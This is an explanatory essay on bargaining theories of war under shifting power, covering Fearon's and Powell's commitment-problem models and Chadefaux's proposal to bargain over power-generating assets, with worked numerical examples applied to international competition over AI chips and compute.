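# Bargaining over Chips and Compute Instead of Outcomes When Power Is Shifting

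## Why a state that is growing stronger puts off a settlement

Bargaining theory, in the study of international relations, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as a province or influence over a neighbour, and they can either agree on a division or fight for it. Negotiation can fail when one of them, the rising state, expects to be stronger later. The rising state has a reason to put off a settlement until its position improves, while the declining state has a reason to force one early, and sometimes can do so only by going to war. Some theorists answer that the two could also bargain over the source of future power, such as land, warships or a weapons programme. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the same theory to the race to build advanced systems, where that source would be computer chips. Whether such a bargain could work depends on why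 negotiation fails without it.

### War as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war ends in. An explanation of war between sensible governments therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching such an agreement, not just that each expected to gain by fighting.

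In his model, the whole prize is worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. The costs of war are cA for A and cB for B, measured in the same units as the prize, so a state that cares little about the prize has, in effect, high costs. A's average payoff from war is p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. Both states prefer a peaceful division that gives A the share x to war whenever x lies between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB.

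In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it, with equal chances of winning. The fight is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the mathematics is the same if p is the proportion of the prize that a state gets instead of its probability of winning everything.

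The result depends on only three mild assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. The states must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And the prize must be divisible, or the states must be able to compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

Fearon argues that states miss the range partly because governments have private information about their armies and resolve that they have good reason to hide or exaggerate. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each will refuse anything under $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Something like this happened before the war of 1904, when Russian leaders thought Japan far too weak to attack, while the Japanese general staff, with much better intelligence, put its own chances at about even.

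Information can't be the whole explanation, though. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell pointed out that on this account a state should become easier to satisfy as its opponent learns what it wants. But in 1939, the more British leaders learned about Hitler's aims, the surer they became that they would rather fight than meet them. This points to Fearon's other explanation.

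### Promises that nobody can enforce

No court can enforce an agreement between states the way it can enforce a contract between firms. Political scientists call this condition anarchy. It explains very little by itself, because it is constant in world politics and most agreements between states still hold well enough. They hold while both parties prefer them to the alternatives. A commitment problem exists when both sides would gain from a deal, but both know in advance that one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

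Even without bad character, a rising state's promise is hard to trust because the state will be stronger when the time comes to keep it. In Fearon's version, this problem arises even though the states understand each other's aims perfectly, those aims never change, and both would like to avoid a war.

The approach to the First World War shows the difficulty. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared how Russia would use it in the Balkans, where Russia's interests clashed with those of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia had reason to fear a German and Austrian attack before its build-up was complete, and might have gained by promising to leave the Balkans alone for good. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the Balkans and Austria would have had to accept it.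 He adds that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down in July 1914, so the fear of Russian growth probably made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause it alone.

### The two-period model

The simplest model of the problem has two periods, with a prize worth 1 to divide in each. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) presents this model as the standard case, then proposes that states trade military capabilities as well. In each period the rising state makes an offer, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the prize in that period and any later one. The model uses four quantities.

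- p1 is the rising state's probability of winning a war fought in the first period.
- p2 is its probability of winning a war fought in the second period, and is larger than p1.
- c is the cost of war to the declining state, which it pays once.
- d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain in the next period is worth today. A state with d = 1 does not mind waiting at all.

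We can solve the model by starting with the second period, when war would give the declining state 1 − p2 − c. The rising state offers exactly that amount (provided it isn't negative), because the declining state will accept it and there is no later period in which generosity could bring a benefit. Nothing the rising state said earlier changes this offer.

Now go back to the first period. The rising state can be as generous as it likes today, but it cannot hand over more than the whole of today's prize, which is 1. The best peace the declining state can hope for is thus worth

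1 + d(1 − p2 − c).

If it fights at once, it wins both prizes with probability 1 − p1 and pays the cost of war, which comes to

(1 + d)(1 − p1) − c.

The declining state attacks when the second amount is larger than the first. Both contain the term 1 + d, which cancels, and what remains rearranges to

p2 > ((1 + d)/d)p1 + ((1 − d)/d)c.

Suppose a rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war now and an 80% chance later, so p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.8. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and neither discounts the future, so d = 1. Fighting now gives the declining state 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. The best available peace gives it all of the first prize and 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1 of the second, for a total of 1.1, so it fights.

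The two prizes together are worth 2, and war destroys 0.2 of that. Suppose the states agreed that the declining state would get all of the first prize and 0.4 of the second. It would end up with 1.4 and the rising state with 0.6, whereas war gives them 1.3 and 0.5, so both prefer the deal. But in the second period the rising state can offer 0.1 instead of the promised 0.4, and the declining state can do no better than accept. Being free to break its promise leaves the rising state worse off, because the result is a war it would have made concessions to avoid. Fearon notes that the declining state also has a commitment problem, because if it could bind itself to fight later rather than give way, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to fight now.

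At d = 1, the cost of war drops out of the condition, leaving p2 > 2 × p1, because the declining state loses c whether it fights or waits. Fighting costs it c directly. If it waits, the rising state offers it c less in the second period, knowing that it will accept that much less to avoid a war.

In the two-period model, the declining state attacks only if the rising state's chance of winning will at least double, which seems a lot. The threshold is this high because today's prize is half of everything at stake, so the rising state can offer a very large concession now. Fearon's own version has infinitely many periods, and there the declining state attacks when d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)². With d = 0.9, p1 = 0.3 and c = 0.1, p2 must exceed about 0.64 in the two-period model but only about 0.33 in the infinite one. One period's prize is then only a tenth of what is at stake, so conceding all of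 it does little to prevent an attack. The threshold therefore depends a good deal on modelling choices. In both versions, though, the underlying obstacle is that the rising state would like to offer some of its future gains in exchange for peace but has no way to commit to handing them over.

### The motive to attack and the motive to wait

In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, not because it fears a later invasion. He cites the war over Kuwait in 1991. Nobody supposed that Iraq would invade the United States, even if it went on to conquer Saudi Arabia. The worry was that Iraq would become a dominant oil producer with a great deal of leverage over its customers.

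Political scientists call this motive preventive. A preventive attack is made now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy distinguishes it from preemption, where a state strikes because it believes it is about to be attacked. Levy argues that the preventive motive grows with how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, and how likely it thinks a later war is.

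The bargaining range moves with p, so a state whose odds are improving can always claim a larger share later, and it would lose that difference by fixing terms permanently at today's odds. Any expected improvement gives it a reason to wait, even one too small to make the declining state attack. If the rising state's odds in the example climb only from 0.3 to 0.5, peace is worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to the declining state and war is worth 1.3, so the declining state has no reason to attack. The rising state still does better by signing nothing permanent until the second period.

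In the two-period model, the states strike a new bargain each period and the old terms lapse, so there is no explicit option to delay. A rising state puts off a settlement by refusing to be bound for longer than one period, though it may make large concessions in the meantime. In the model, it gives up as much of today's prize as it must to avoid being attacked, because tomorrow's prize is worth more to it. A growing power's concessions are therefore not enough to show that it is ready to settle.

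An arrangement might therefore remove the motive to attack but leave the motive to delay. An agreement that slowed the rising state's growth just enough to make an attack unprofitable would prevent a war, but the dispute could stay open for years while the rising state waited for the growth that remained.

### One mechanism behind three kinds of war

Fearon had described three commitment problems: preventive war, war caused by the advantage of striking first, and war over places that are themselves sources of strength. Powell showed that the same thing is going on in all of them. Two parties divide a stream of benefits and can't commit to future divisions. Each can use force to lock in an expected share, at a cost, and the amount each can lock in changes over time. Bargaining must break down if

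d × (the rising state's value for war next period) − (its value for war now) > (everything there is to divide) − (both states' values for war now, added together).

The left side of the inequality measures the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus that fighting would destroy. When the shift is larger than the surplus, no credible offer will keep the declining state from fighting.

This is a more demanding test than the two-period condition because it allows the declining state to receive everything beyond the minimum its rival would accept in the second period. In Chadefaux's model, the rising state makes every offer and so keeps the surplus. The 0.3 and 0.8 example is exactly at the threshold of Powell's test. War is worth 0.5 to the rising state now and 0.7 later, a shift of 0.2, and the surplus is also 0.2. If the declining state could dictate the terms in the second period,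 it would get 0.3 in that period, and peace would be worth 1.3 to it, the same as war. If p2 were 0.85, the declining state would fight no matter who made the offers.

In preventive war, the shift in power comes from outside the negotiation, for instance from faster economic growth, whereas with a first-strike advantage it comes from the decision to keep talking. Suppose each of two states would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.3 if its opponent did, and war costs each of them 0.1. Either could expect 0.6 of the prize by striking first, so each needs at least 0.6 to hold back, and no division can give both that much. A state that negotiates gives up its own chance to strike first and gives its rival one, which suddenly shifts the odds in the rival's favor. Fearon doubted that advantages this large often cause war on their own. The governments of 1914, for example, had been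 at peace for years with the same weapons.

In the third kind of case, the concession shifts the balance of power. Fearon and Powell both use the example of the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel. Fearon also describes the Soviet demand in 1939 for some small Finnish islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands were worth little in themselves, but the Finns refused, in large part because they believed Stalin would use the improved position to press for more. The Winter War followed. Powell found it surprising that this kind of case belongs with the others, since here the agreement causes the shift in power that makes it unsafe.

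In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars, but admits that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may look implausible. States choose how much to spend on arms, so one that sees its power declining can usually spend more and recover some of it. The theory therefore applies most strongly where the declining state can't quickly match the source of the new power.

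### Outcomes, assets and chips

States bargain over both outcomes and power-generating assets. An outcome is something they value for itself, such as income or influence. A power-generating asset, such as a fleet or a weapons programme, is something that gives a state more bargaining power tomorrow if it holds it today. Chadefaux draws much the same distinction between benefits and capabilities, observing that cannons do not add to anyone's utility. The two categories often overlap, since farmland feeds people and also supports an army, and money can be turned into either. The distinction still matters because the two-period model takes p2 as given. If p2 depends on an asset that a state could decline to build or could hand over, states can negotiate over p2 itself.

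AI chips are processors designed to do huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and compute is the processing capacity they supply. Developers make an AI model in a training run, which takes weeks or months on many chips. The finished model runs on the same kind of chips, so a country's stock limits both what it can build and how much work its models can do. Analysts count the stock in "H100-equivalents", which measure a chip's performance relative to a widely used processor from the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, and notes that a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres. Five American companies held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip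 Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5%, a share that had been falling. If compute is the measure, the rising state is the United States, which is already ahead.

Those who regard chips as power-generating assets expect AI to change the military balance, perhaps abruptly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the fear that a state with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could quickly gain a decisive advantage, for example by finding a rival's missile submarines or building a defence that no missile could penetrate. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two explanations to this race and thinks the commitment problem is the more dangerous. The United States would have to promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained such an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes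 that making this promise believable would be hard if those adversaries were confident of the worst, and much easier if they were unsure.

States may well be unsure how much a lead in chips would shift power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to doubt that such a shift would lead to a preventive war. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Chips are also less closely tied to capability than battleships were to sea power. Stanford HAI mentions that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B comes close to Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), thanks to better-chosen training data. Applying the theory to chips requires a power function, p(x), which turns a state's share x of the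 assets into its probability of winning a war. An admiral in 1914 could have sketched this function for battleships, but for compute it is still mostly guesswork.

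## The case that states can bargain over power itself

In the two-period model, the declining state attacks because its rival's odds of winning a war are about to improve. But those odds depend partly on things governments control, such as warships and weapons programmes. Chadefaux therefore asks why a rising state would let its growth provoke a war that leaves it worse off, when it could give up some of the capability that worries its rival. This could work even though nobody can enforce a promise to be generous later, because a state that has scrapped its new battleships has to bargain without them.

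Chadefaux finds the same logic in theories of domestic politics. A ruling elite that can't credibly promise to share its wealth may extend the vote instead, which gives poorer citizens a say in future bargaining. Governments hand monetary policy to independent central banks for a similar reason. Chadefaux's examples of bargains between states include demilitarised zones and the Washington naval treaty of 1922. He thinks such bargains are probably more common than they look, because a state may never start a build-up that it expects to cause a war.

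Powell traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. Chadefaux replies that to explain a war between two states, we also need to know what stopped them from bargaining over the shift, or made such a bargain not worth making.

### An offer with two parts

Chadefaux keeps the two periods and the prize worth 1, and adds a stock of resources, also of size 1, that are useful only for fighting. The power function is now p(r), the rising state's probability of winning a war when it holds a share r of these resources. This probability is 0 if the state has none of them and 1 if it has all of them. It changes continuously with the state's share and never falls as that share grows.

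The initial division of resources fixes p1, the rising state's odds in the first period, and the division the states agree on during that period fixes p2, its odds in the second. An offer is now a pair (x, r), where x is the rising state's share of today's prize and r is the share of resources it will hold when the next period begins. The declining state must accept both parts or fight.

The second period works as before. The rising state offers 1 − p2 − c, which is what war would give its rival, and the rival accepts. Now suppose that in the first period the rising state proposes to leave the resources where they are and to split the prize according to today's odds, taking p1 for itself. Because the resources don't move, p2 equals p1, and the declining state's total is

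(1 − p1) + d(1 − p1 − c) = (1 + d)(1 − p1) − dc.

War would give it (1 + d)(1 − p1) − c. Since d is at most 1, the offer is at least as good, and it accepts. The rising state keeps p1 today and p1 + c tomorrow, which comes to

(1 + d)p1 + dc.

From war it would get (1 + d)p1 minus its own costs, which is less.

The rising state may have even better offers to make. But it can always make this one, which it always prefers to war, so it will never make an offer that it expects its rival to refuse. This proves Chadefaux's Proposition 2, that every equilibrium is peaceful. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither state could gain by changing its own at any stage. The proof also holds if the states differ in patience or dislike risk.

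The result holds however large the shift would have been, because these calculations don't include the odds the rising state could have reached without an agreement. Those odds matter only if the states leave the resources out of the negotiation.

### How much the rising state has to give up

In the earlier example, the rising state's chance of winning a war increases from 0.3 to 0.8, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and neither state discounts the future. The declining state attacks because war is worth 1.3 to it and the best available peace is worth only 1.1.

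Suppose the rising state can now limit its later odds of winning, p2. The declining state will get 0.9 − p2 of the second prize and can get at most all of the first, so the best peace is worth 1.9 − p2 to it. This is at least as much as it would get from war if p2 is 0.6 or less. At exactly 0.6, the rising state gives up all of today's prize and gets 0.7 tomorrow, compared with 0.5 from war. To reach this deal, it has to give up only 0.2 of the 0.5 increase it expected in its odds.

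It could also give up more power and keep more of today's prize:

| Rising state's later odds | Its share today | Its share later | Its total | Declining state's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no limit) | war | war | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The rising state ends up with the same total in every peaceful row, 0.2 more than it would get from war. That 0.2 is what the fighting would have destroyed, and the rising state takes all of it because it makes every offer. Its reason to avoid permanent terms differs between the rows, though. When its odds of winning are held at 0.3, it expects no better bargaining position later. At 0.6 there is no war, but it does better by waiting before it agrees to anything lasting.

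### What the proof takes for granted

In Chadefaux's model, power shifts only if the states agree to move the resources. Real states also grow for reasons they don't negotiate over. Suppose that 0.3 of the expected rise in the rising state's odds comes from a missile programme and 0.2 from ordinary economic growth. Cancelling the programme then holds the later odds to 0.5, and the declining state accepts. If the programme accounts for only 0.1 of the rise, the later odds are still 0.7 without it. The best peace is then worth 1.2 to the declining state, and it fights. The argument therefore holds with some outside growth, provided that the negotiable part of the shift is large enough.

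The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If that continued, today's chips would make up only about 9% of the stock in two years. A one-off transfer of chips would therefore have little lasting effect, and a useful deal would have to cover chips not yet made.

The model also assumes complete information, so both states know the odds and each other's costs. Chadefaux makes this assumption to isolate the effect of shifting power, not because he thinks it is realistic. A rising state that misjudges its rival's costs can still offer too little, whether or not the offer includes weapons.

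Uncertainty is less of an obstacle to a bargain when both states share it. The result still holds when growth rates are uncertain, according to *Negotiating Power*, the doctoral dissertation in which Chadefaux (2009) first made the argument. In the example, the declining state would accept an even chance that the later odds will be 0.5 or 0.7 as readily as a certain 0.6, because its later share changes linearly with the odds. So two governments that are equally unsure how much power more compute will bring could still strike a bargain. Agreement is harder if the rising state knows which figure is right or can build in secret.

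The proof also requires resources that states can give up in whatever amount is needed, which is not true of a first nuclear weapon. Morale, training and knowledge are awkward in another way, since a state can't hand them over at all. Chadefaux's answer is to write power as

p = M^a × I^(1 − a),

where M stands for material capabilities, I for immaterial ones, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the material part. However high I is, p falls to zero as M does, because resolve doesn't win a war without weapons. A state can therefore reach any lower level of power by cutting M alone.

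Chips would be the material part of AI capability, and algorithms much of the immaterial part. If the two had equal weight (a = 0.5), a state whose algorithms became twice as good would have to halve its chips to keep its power unchanged. If chips had a weight of only a quarter, it would have to give up seven-eighths of them. The formula is only an illustration, but it implies that a fixed ceiling on chips would limit power less as algorithms improved.

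Chadefaux's model also simplifies by letting the agreement set future resources directly. In practice, a rising state that has promised not to build must decide each year whether to keep its promise. *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) adds repeated, costly arming to an older model of Powell's. Earlier work on conventional weapons predicted war, but the paper finds that a "grand bargain", backed by the declining state's threat to fight, is also possible. War remains an equilibrium too, so this model only allows the peace that Proposition 2 guarantees.

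### Assets that states also value for themselves

The resources discussed so far have no peaceful use. Chadefaux admits that few assets are like this, and describes a continuum with weapons and forts towards one end and religious monuments at the other. Even taxis can be military assets, as in 1914, when the French army requisitioned Paris taxis to carry troops to the Battle of the Marne.

He then examines the most difficult case, in which there is only one asset. The states value territory for itself, and the division of territory also decides the odds, so p2 = p(x), where x is the share that the rising state holds in the first period. The set-up comes from an earlier model by Fearon, in which both states value the future equally and never fight as long as power changes smoothly. Chadefaux lets their discount factors differ. Write dR for the rising state's and dD for the declining state's,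 and let war cost each of them c. For risk-neutral states, peace requires a single x that satisfies both of these conditions:

x + dR(p(x) + c) ≥ (1 + dR)p1 − c

(1 − x) + dD(1 − p(x) − c) ≥ (1 + dD)(1 − p1) − c

Each line compares what a state gets from the deal, today and tomorrow, with what it would get by fighting now. Under Proposition 3, war occurs if no x satisfies both conditions.

Chadefaux gives a worked example in the dissertation. The rising state holds a quarter of the territory, and its probability of winning a war is the square root of its share, or one half. It cares only about the present (dR = 0), while its rival weighs both periods equally (dD = 1). War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.4 to the rising state, so it insists on at least 0.4 of the territory today. That much land would raise its probability of winning in the next period to about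 0.63. The declining state would then get 0.6 now and 0.27 later, a total of 0.87, which is less than the 0.9 it can get by fighting.

Impatience is harmful here because land and power can only be traded together. An impatient state would willingly trade future power for present goods, which is why unequal patience did no harm in Proposition 2. If the two states could negotiate over land and armies separately, the rising state could take its 0.4 of the land and accept a limit on its army that kept its odds at 0.5. The declining state would then get 0.6 now and 0.4 later, which is better for it than war.

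Equal patience would also solve the problem. If the rising state valued the future as much as its rival does, it could hold 0.3 of the territory today and expect to claim about 0.65 tomorrow. War would then be worth 0.9 to each state, while this deal would give the rising state 0.95 and the declining state 1.05. The dissertation also suggests renegotiating so often that no single concession has to be large, but the 2011 article leaves this remedy out.

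Economists have found other limits on buying peace with a resource that has several uses. In *Peace agreements without commitment*, Bevia and Corchon (2010) model two fully informed countries that cannot sign binding agreements. A transfer of money prevents war in many cases. Usually the rich country pays the poor one, but the poor country pays if the rich one is also very good at fighting. No transfer prevents war if the countries' resources are extremely unequal or if war costs little enough. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019) likewise find that transfers can help but do not always prevent war in a model where countries choose between arms and consumption.

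Chadefaux suggests that autocrats are likely to be more patient than democratic leaders, who face elections. Under Proposition 3, the worst combination would then be a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy. China and the United States are such a pair if compute is the measure. But this prediction is a weak basis for expecting trouble. Chadefaux warns that a government's discount rate is hard to observe, and that its effect would be hard to separate from other differences between democracies and autocracies.

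The other half of the problem, an asset with two uses, applies to chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI as a possible foundation of both economic and military power, since it could automate labour and help one state dominate another. Much of the money spent on AI is private, and OpenAI researchers quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* thought it plausible in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country. Scrapping a battleship saves a state money, whereas giving up compute means losing products and growth. This is close to Chadefaux's example of a concession too damaging to make, in which China might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours.

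States would give up less under a limit if it could separate the threatening uses of chips from the rest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses chips with built-in mechanisms that might let a state show that its AI systems do not endanger others. In Chadefaux's terms, this would turn one asset back into two. But nobody has yet developed tests that hold up against a determined cheat, and it is hard to list every dangerous capability in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the deeper objection that even an AI system that can't design weapons may speed up general research whose results may have military uses. Blocking all such research would remove much of the chips' peacetime value.

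### A third state

Proposition 2 also assumes that only two states are involved. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) reports that disputes with more than two participants become wars about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for disputes between two. This doesn't show that extra participants cause wars, since serious disputes may attract more participants. But Gallop's model shows how they could. In the model, three states disagree about a policy, and each could attack either of the other two. Sometimes no compromise satisfies all three, even with complete information and perfectly enforceable agreements. If the states are dividing a good instead, there is always a division that all three would accept.

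Chadefaux's problem arises even when the states are dividing territory, because a concession to one neighbour weakens the state that makes it against another. In his model, a rising state shares one territory with a declining state and a different one with a third state. The declining state and the third state have no dealings with each other, and no states form alliances. In each of the two periods, the rising state bargains first with the third state and then with the declining one. All the land a state holds adds to its strength against every other state.

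By conceding land, the rising state can satisfy the declining one, but it is then certain to meet the third state in a weakened condition. War is a gamble. If the rising state wins, it takes all of the disputed territory and meets the third state stronger than before. If it loses, it meets the third state weaker still. Let q be the third state's chance of beating the rising state in each of these situations, and let p1 be the rising state's chance of beating the declining one now. Proposition 4 states that war occurs if

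q(after a deal) > p1 × q(after a win) + (1 − p1) × q(after a defeat) + (both sides' war costs)/d.

The left side is the third state's odds if the rising state makes concessions. The right side is that state's average odds if the rising state fights, plus a term for what the fighting destroys.

Suppose the rising state would beat the declining one with probability 0.6. The third state's chance of beating the rising state would then be 0.2 if the rising state won that war, 0.8 if it lost and 0.7 if it made a deal instead. With war costs of 0.1 each and no discounting, the right side is 0.12 + 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.64. This is less than 0.7, so the rising state prefers war. If a smaller concession were enough and the third state's chance after a deal were only 0.6, the rising state would prefer to settle. A declining state that is losing ground faster needs a larger concession, which makes war more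 likely.

Chadefaux thinks that additional neighbours make this worse, because one concession weakens the rising state in several negotiations at once. He presents the model as an illustration of the obstacle rather than a general result about three-sided bargaining, and alliances could change the result. In the dissertation he attributes the problem to concessions that a state can't target at one rival. Some concessions can be targeted. For example, Iran could limit its long-range missiles without becoming weaker against its closest neighbours.

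Compute is hard to direct at a single rival in this way, since a data centre is equally useful against any of them. If the United States accepted a ceiling to reassure China, it would also have less compute to set against every other country. It could probably accept this at present, since American companies own most of the world's AI chips. The disadvantage would grow if other countries built large stocks of chips while the ceiling was in force. One remedy would be to include those countries in the agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could require the approval of several states before a large training run begins.

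### Domestic politics

Chadefaux's remaining exception concerns domestic politics. Land and weapons often carry prestige or religious meaning, so a leader who concedes them may suffer political damage far out of proportion to their military value. In 1930, Prime Minister Hamaguchi's government in Japan agreed to a naval treaty in London that many right-wing politicians and army officers regarded as a betrayal of their country's growing influence. He was the target of an assassination attempt that year.

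A government may accept a schedule of arms reductions and mean to keep it, but its successor may abandon it, perhaps because a military faction that values weapons for their own sake has come to power. Changes in leadership therefore create a second commitment problem, in addition to the one caused by shifting power.

The rising state can sometimes compensate by conceding more at the start. In the example, suppose that a new government might abandon the agreement before the second period, which would return the odds to 0.8. If the chance of this is 20%, the rising state has to hold its odds under the agreement to 0.55 instead of 0.6, so that they still average 0.6. If the chance is 50%, it has to hold them to 0.4, and above 75%, even complete disarmament is not enough.

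*Demonstrating Restraint* describes a version of this problem for AI. A state's intentions can change, because officials are replaced and those who stay may change their minds, but standard models of how states signal their intentions treat them as fixed. Rivals may suspect that American aims would become more aggressive as the United States neared dominance, and its present behaviour is poor evidence of how it would act in a situation no government has been in.

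A compute limit would be especially vulnerable to a change of government. Chips age quickly and the stock keeps growing, so each new government would have to keep refusing to buy or build above the limit. A sunken fleet, by contrast, takes years to replace, and ceded territory is hard to recover. Each government would also have to restrain the companies that own most of the hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations says these companies' influence is comparable in some respects to that of countries, and thinks they could set technical standards that limit what governments can regulate.

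## The case that power changes hands in small steps

Chadefaux's hardest case, in which land is both the prize and a source of military strength, comes from Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Fearon found that a state facing demands for such land normally gives way a little at a time, even though it knows that one concession will lead to others, rather than fighting at once or refusing to give up anything. War requires either an asset that states can't divide finely or a sudden jump in power.

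### One demand per period

Two states together hold all the territory. In each period, state 1 announces a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. If state 2 accepts, both enjoy their land for that period and the game continues. War ends the game, and the winner holds all the territory from then on. Each state also suffers a one-off loss, c1 for state 1 and c2 for state 2.

State 1's chance of winning a war depends on x, the share of land it held in the previous period. It now demands a share y. If state 2 fights, state 1 wins with probability p(x). If state 2 accepts, state 1 will win any war in the next period with probability p(y). Fearon suggests picturing the demand as a sudden land grab. If state 2 fights back immediately, state 1 has had no time to turn its new land into military strength.

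Holding the whole prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − d) today, or 10 if d is 0.9. Fighting therefore gives state 2

(1 − p(x))/(1 − d) − c2.

If it accepts, it gets 1 − y now and faces another demand in the next period. State 1 will never offer it more than it could get by fighting then, and it will never take less, so its future position is worth exactly what a war would be worth. State 2 is just willing to accept when

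(1 − p(x))/(1 − d) − c2 = (1 − y) + d × [(1 − p(y))/(1 − d) − c2].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting terms gives a simpler rule for the demand:

d × p(y) + (1 − d) × y = p(x) + c2(1 − d)².

Suppose p is continuous, so a tiny change in territory makes only a tiny change in the odds. The value to state 2 of accepting then falls smoothly as the demand rises, and state 1 demands the amount at which accepting and fighting are worth the same to state 2. State 1 therefore keeps everything a war would have destroyed and has no reason to start one. Fearon proves that this is the only equilibrium. Sometimes the demand is less than state 1 already holds, in which case state 1 gives land back. If state 2 is so weak that it would rather surrender everything than fight, state 1 demands everything.

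The proof covers states that dislike risk, but it assumes that both states discount the future at the same rate. Chadefaux found that unequal patience can cause war even when power changes smoothly.

### Slicing the salami

The simplest power function is p(x) = x, where a state with 60% of the land has a 60% chance of winning. The rule then becomes y = x + c2(1 − d)². With c2 = 0.5 and d = 0.9, state 1 takes another 0.5% of the land each period.

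Starting from an even split, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to state 2. If it accepts a demand for 0.505, it keeps 0.495 now. In the next period its position will be worth 0.495 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.45, or 4.005 after discounting, so accepting is also worth 0.495 + 4.005 = 4.5. It accepts, accepts again when the demand rises to 0.51, and has nothing left after 100 periods. Strategists call this salami tactics, and it works because no single demand is large enough to justify a war.

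If the land had no effect on power, state 1 would demand 0.05 at once and never ask for more. When land does bring power, state 2 would fight rather than give up 0.05 at once, because accepting would be worth only 4.05 to it. Fear of later demands therefore makes its first concession only a tenth as large. But the concessions add up to 0.05 after ten periods and continue after that. More patient states concede less at a time. With d = 0.99, each concession is only 0.00005, and state 1 needs 100 periods to collect the 0.005 it would have got immediately if land had no effect on power.

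State 2 disappears in this example largely because state 1 makes every demand. When p(x) = x, neither state ever prefers fighting to keeping what it has, and Fearon points out that a different negotiating procedure could produce almost any outcome.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004) reach a similar conclusion about gradual payment in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*. In their model, a weaker state that can't rely on promises does better to pay a potential aggressor in a continuous stream than in a lump sum. The resulting peace can be self-enforcing even if the payments shift the balance of power. Unlike Fearon's peace, though, it may be impossible when the parties dislike risk.

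### Where the concessions stop

Scholars of international relations speak of offence dominance when taking territory is relatively easy and of defence dominance when it is hard, but they define these terms in several ways. Fearon uses the slope of the power function near an even split, which he calls b. His formula is

p(x) = (1 − b)/2 + bx,

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Defence dominates when b is below 1. At b = 0.5, a state with only 20% of the land still has a 35% chance of winning. Offence dominates when b is above 1. At b = 2, a state with 60% of the land has a 70% chance, and one with 75% is certain to win.

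State 1's share stops changing when the share it demands is the share it already has. Setting y equal to x in the rule gives x = p(x) + c2(1 − d). At this resting point, state 1's share exceeds its probability of winning by 0.05 with the numbers used here. The resting point is 0.6 when b = 0.5 and 0.45 when b = 2, but state 1's share tends to move towards only the first of these.

| Slope b | State 1's share at the start | After one period | In the end |
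|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.873 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.503 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.397 | 0.05 |

With b = 0.5, a state's strength exceeds its share when it holds 0.2 of the land, so it can demand more. But each gain adds only half as much to its odds, so its share gradually catches up with its strength. With b = 2, each gain adds twice as much to its odds, so a state that can demand a little today can demand more tomorrow. State 2 now lasts only 36 periods from an even split. If state 1 starts just below 0.45, the process reverses, and state 1 has to keep appeasing state 2 even though state 1 makes all the offers. State 1 ends with 0.05 of the land, which it keeps only because state 2 would lose as much in a war to take it as the land is worth.

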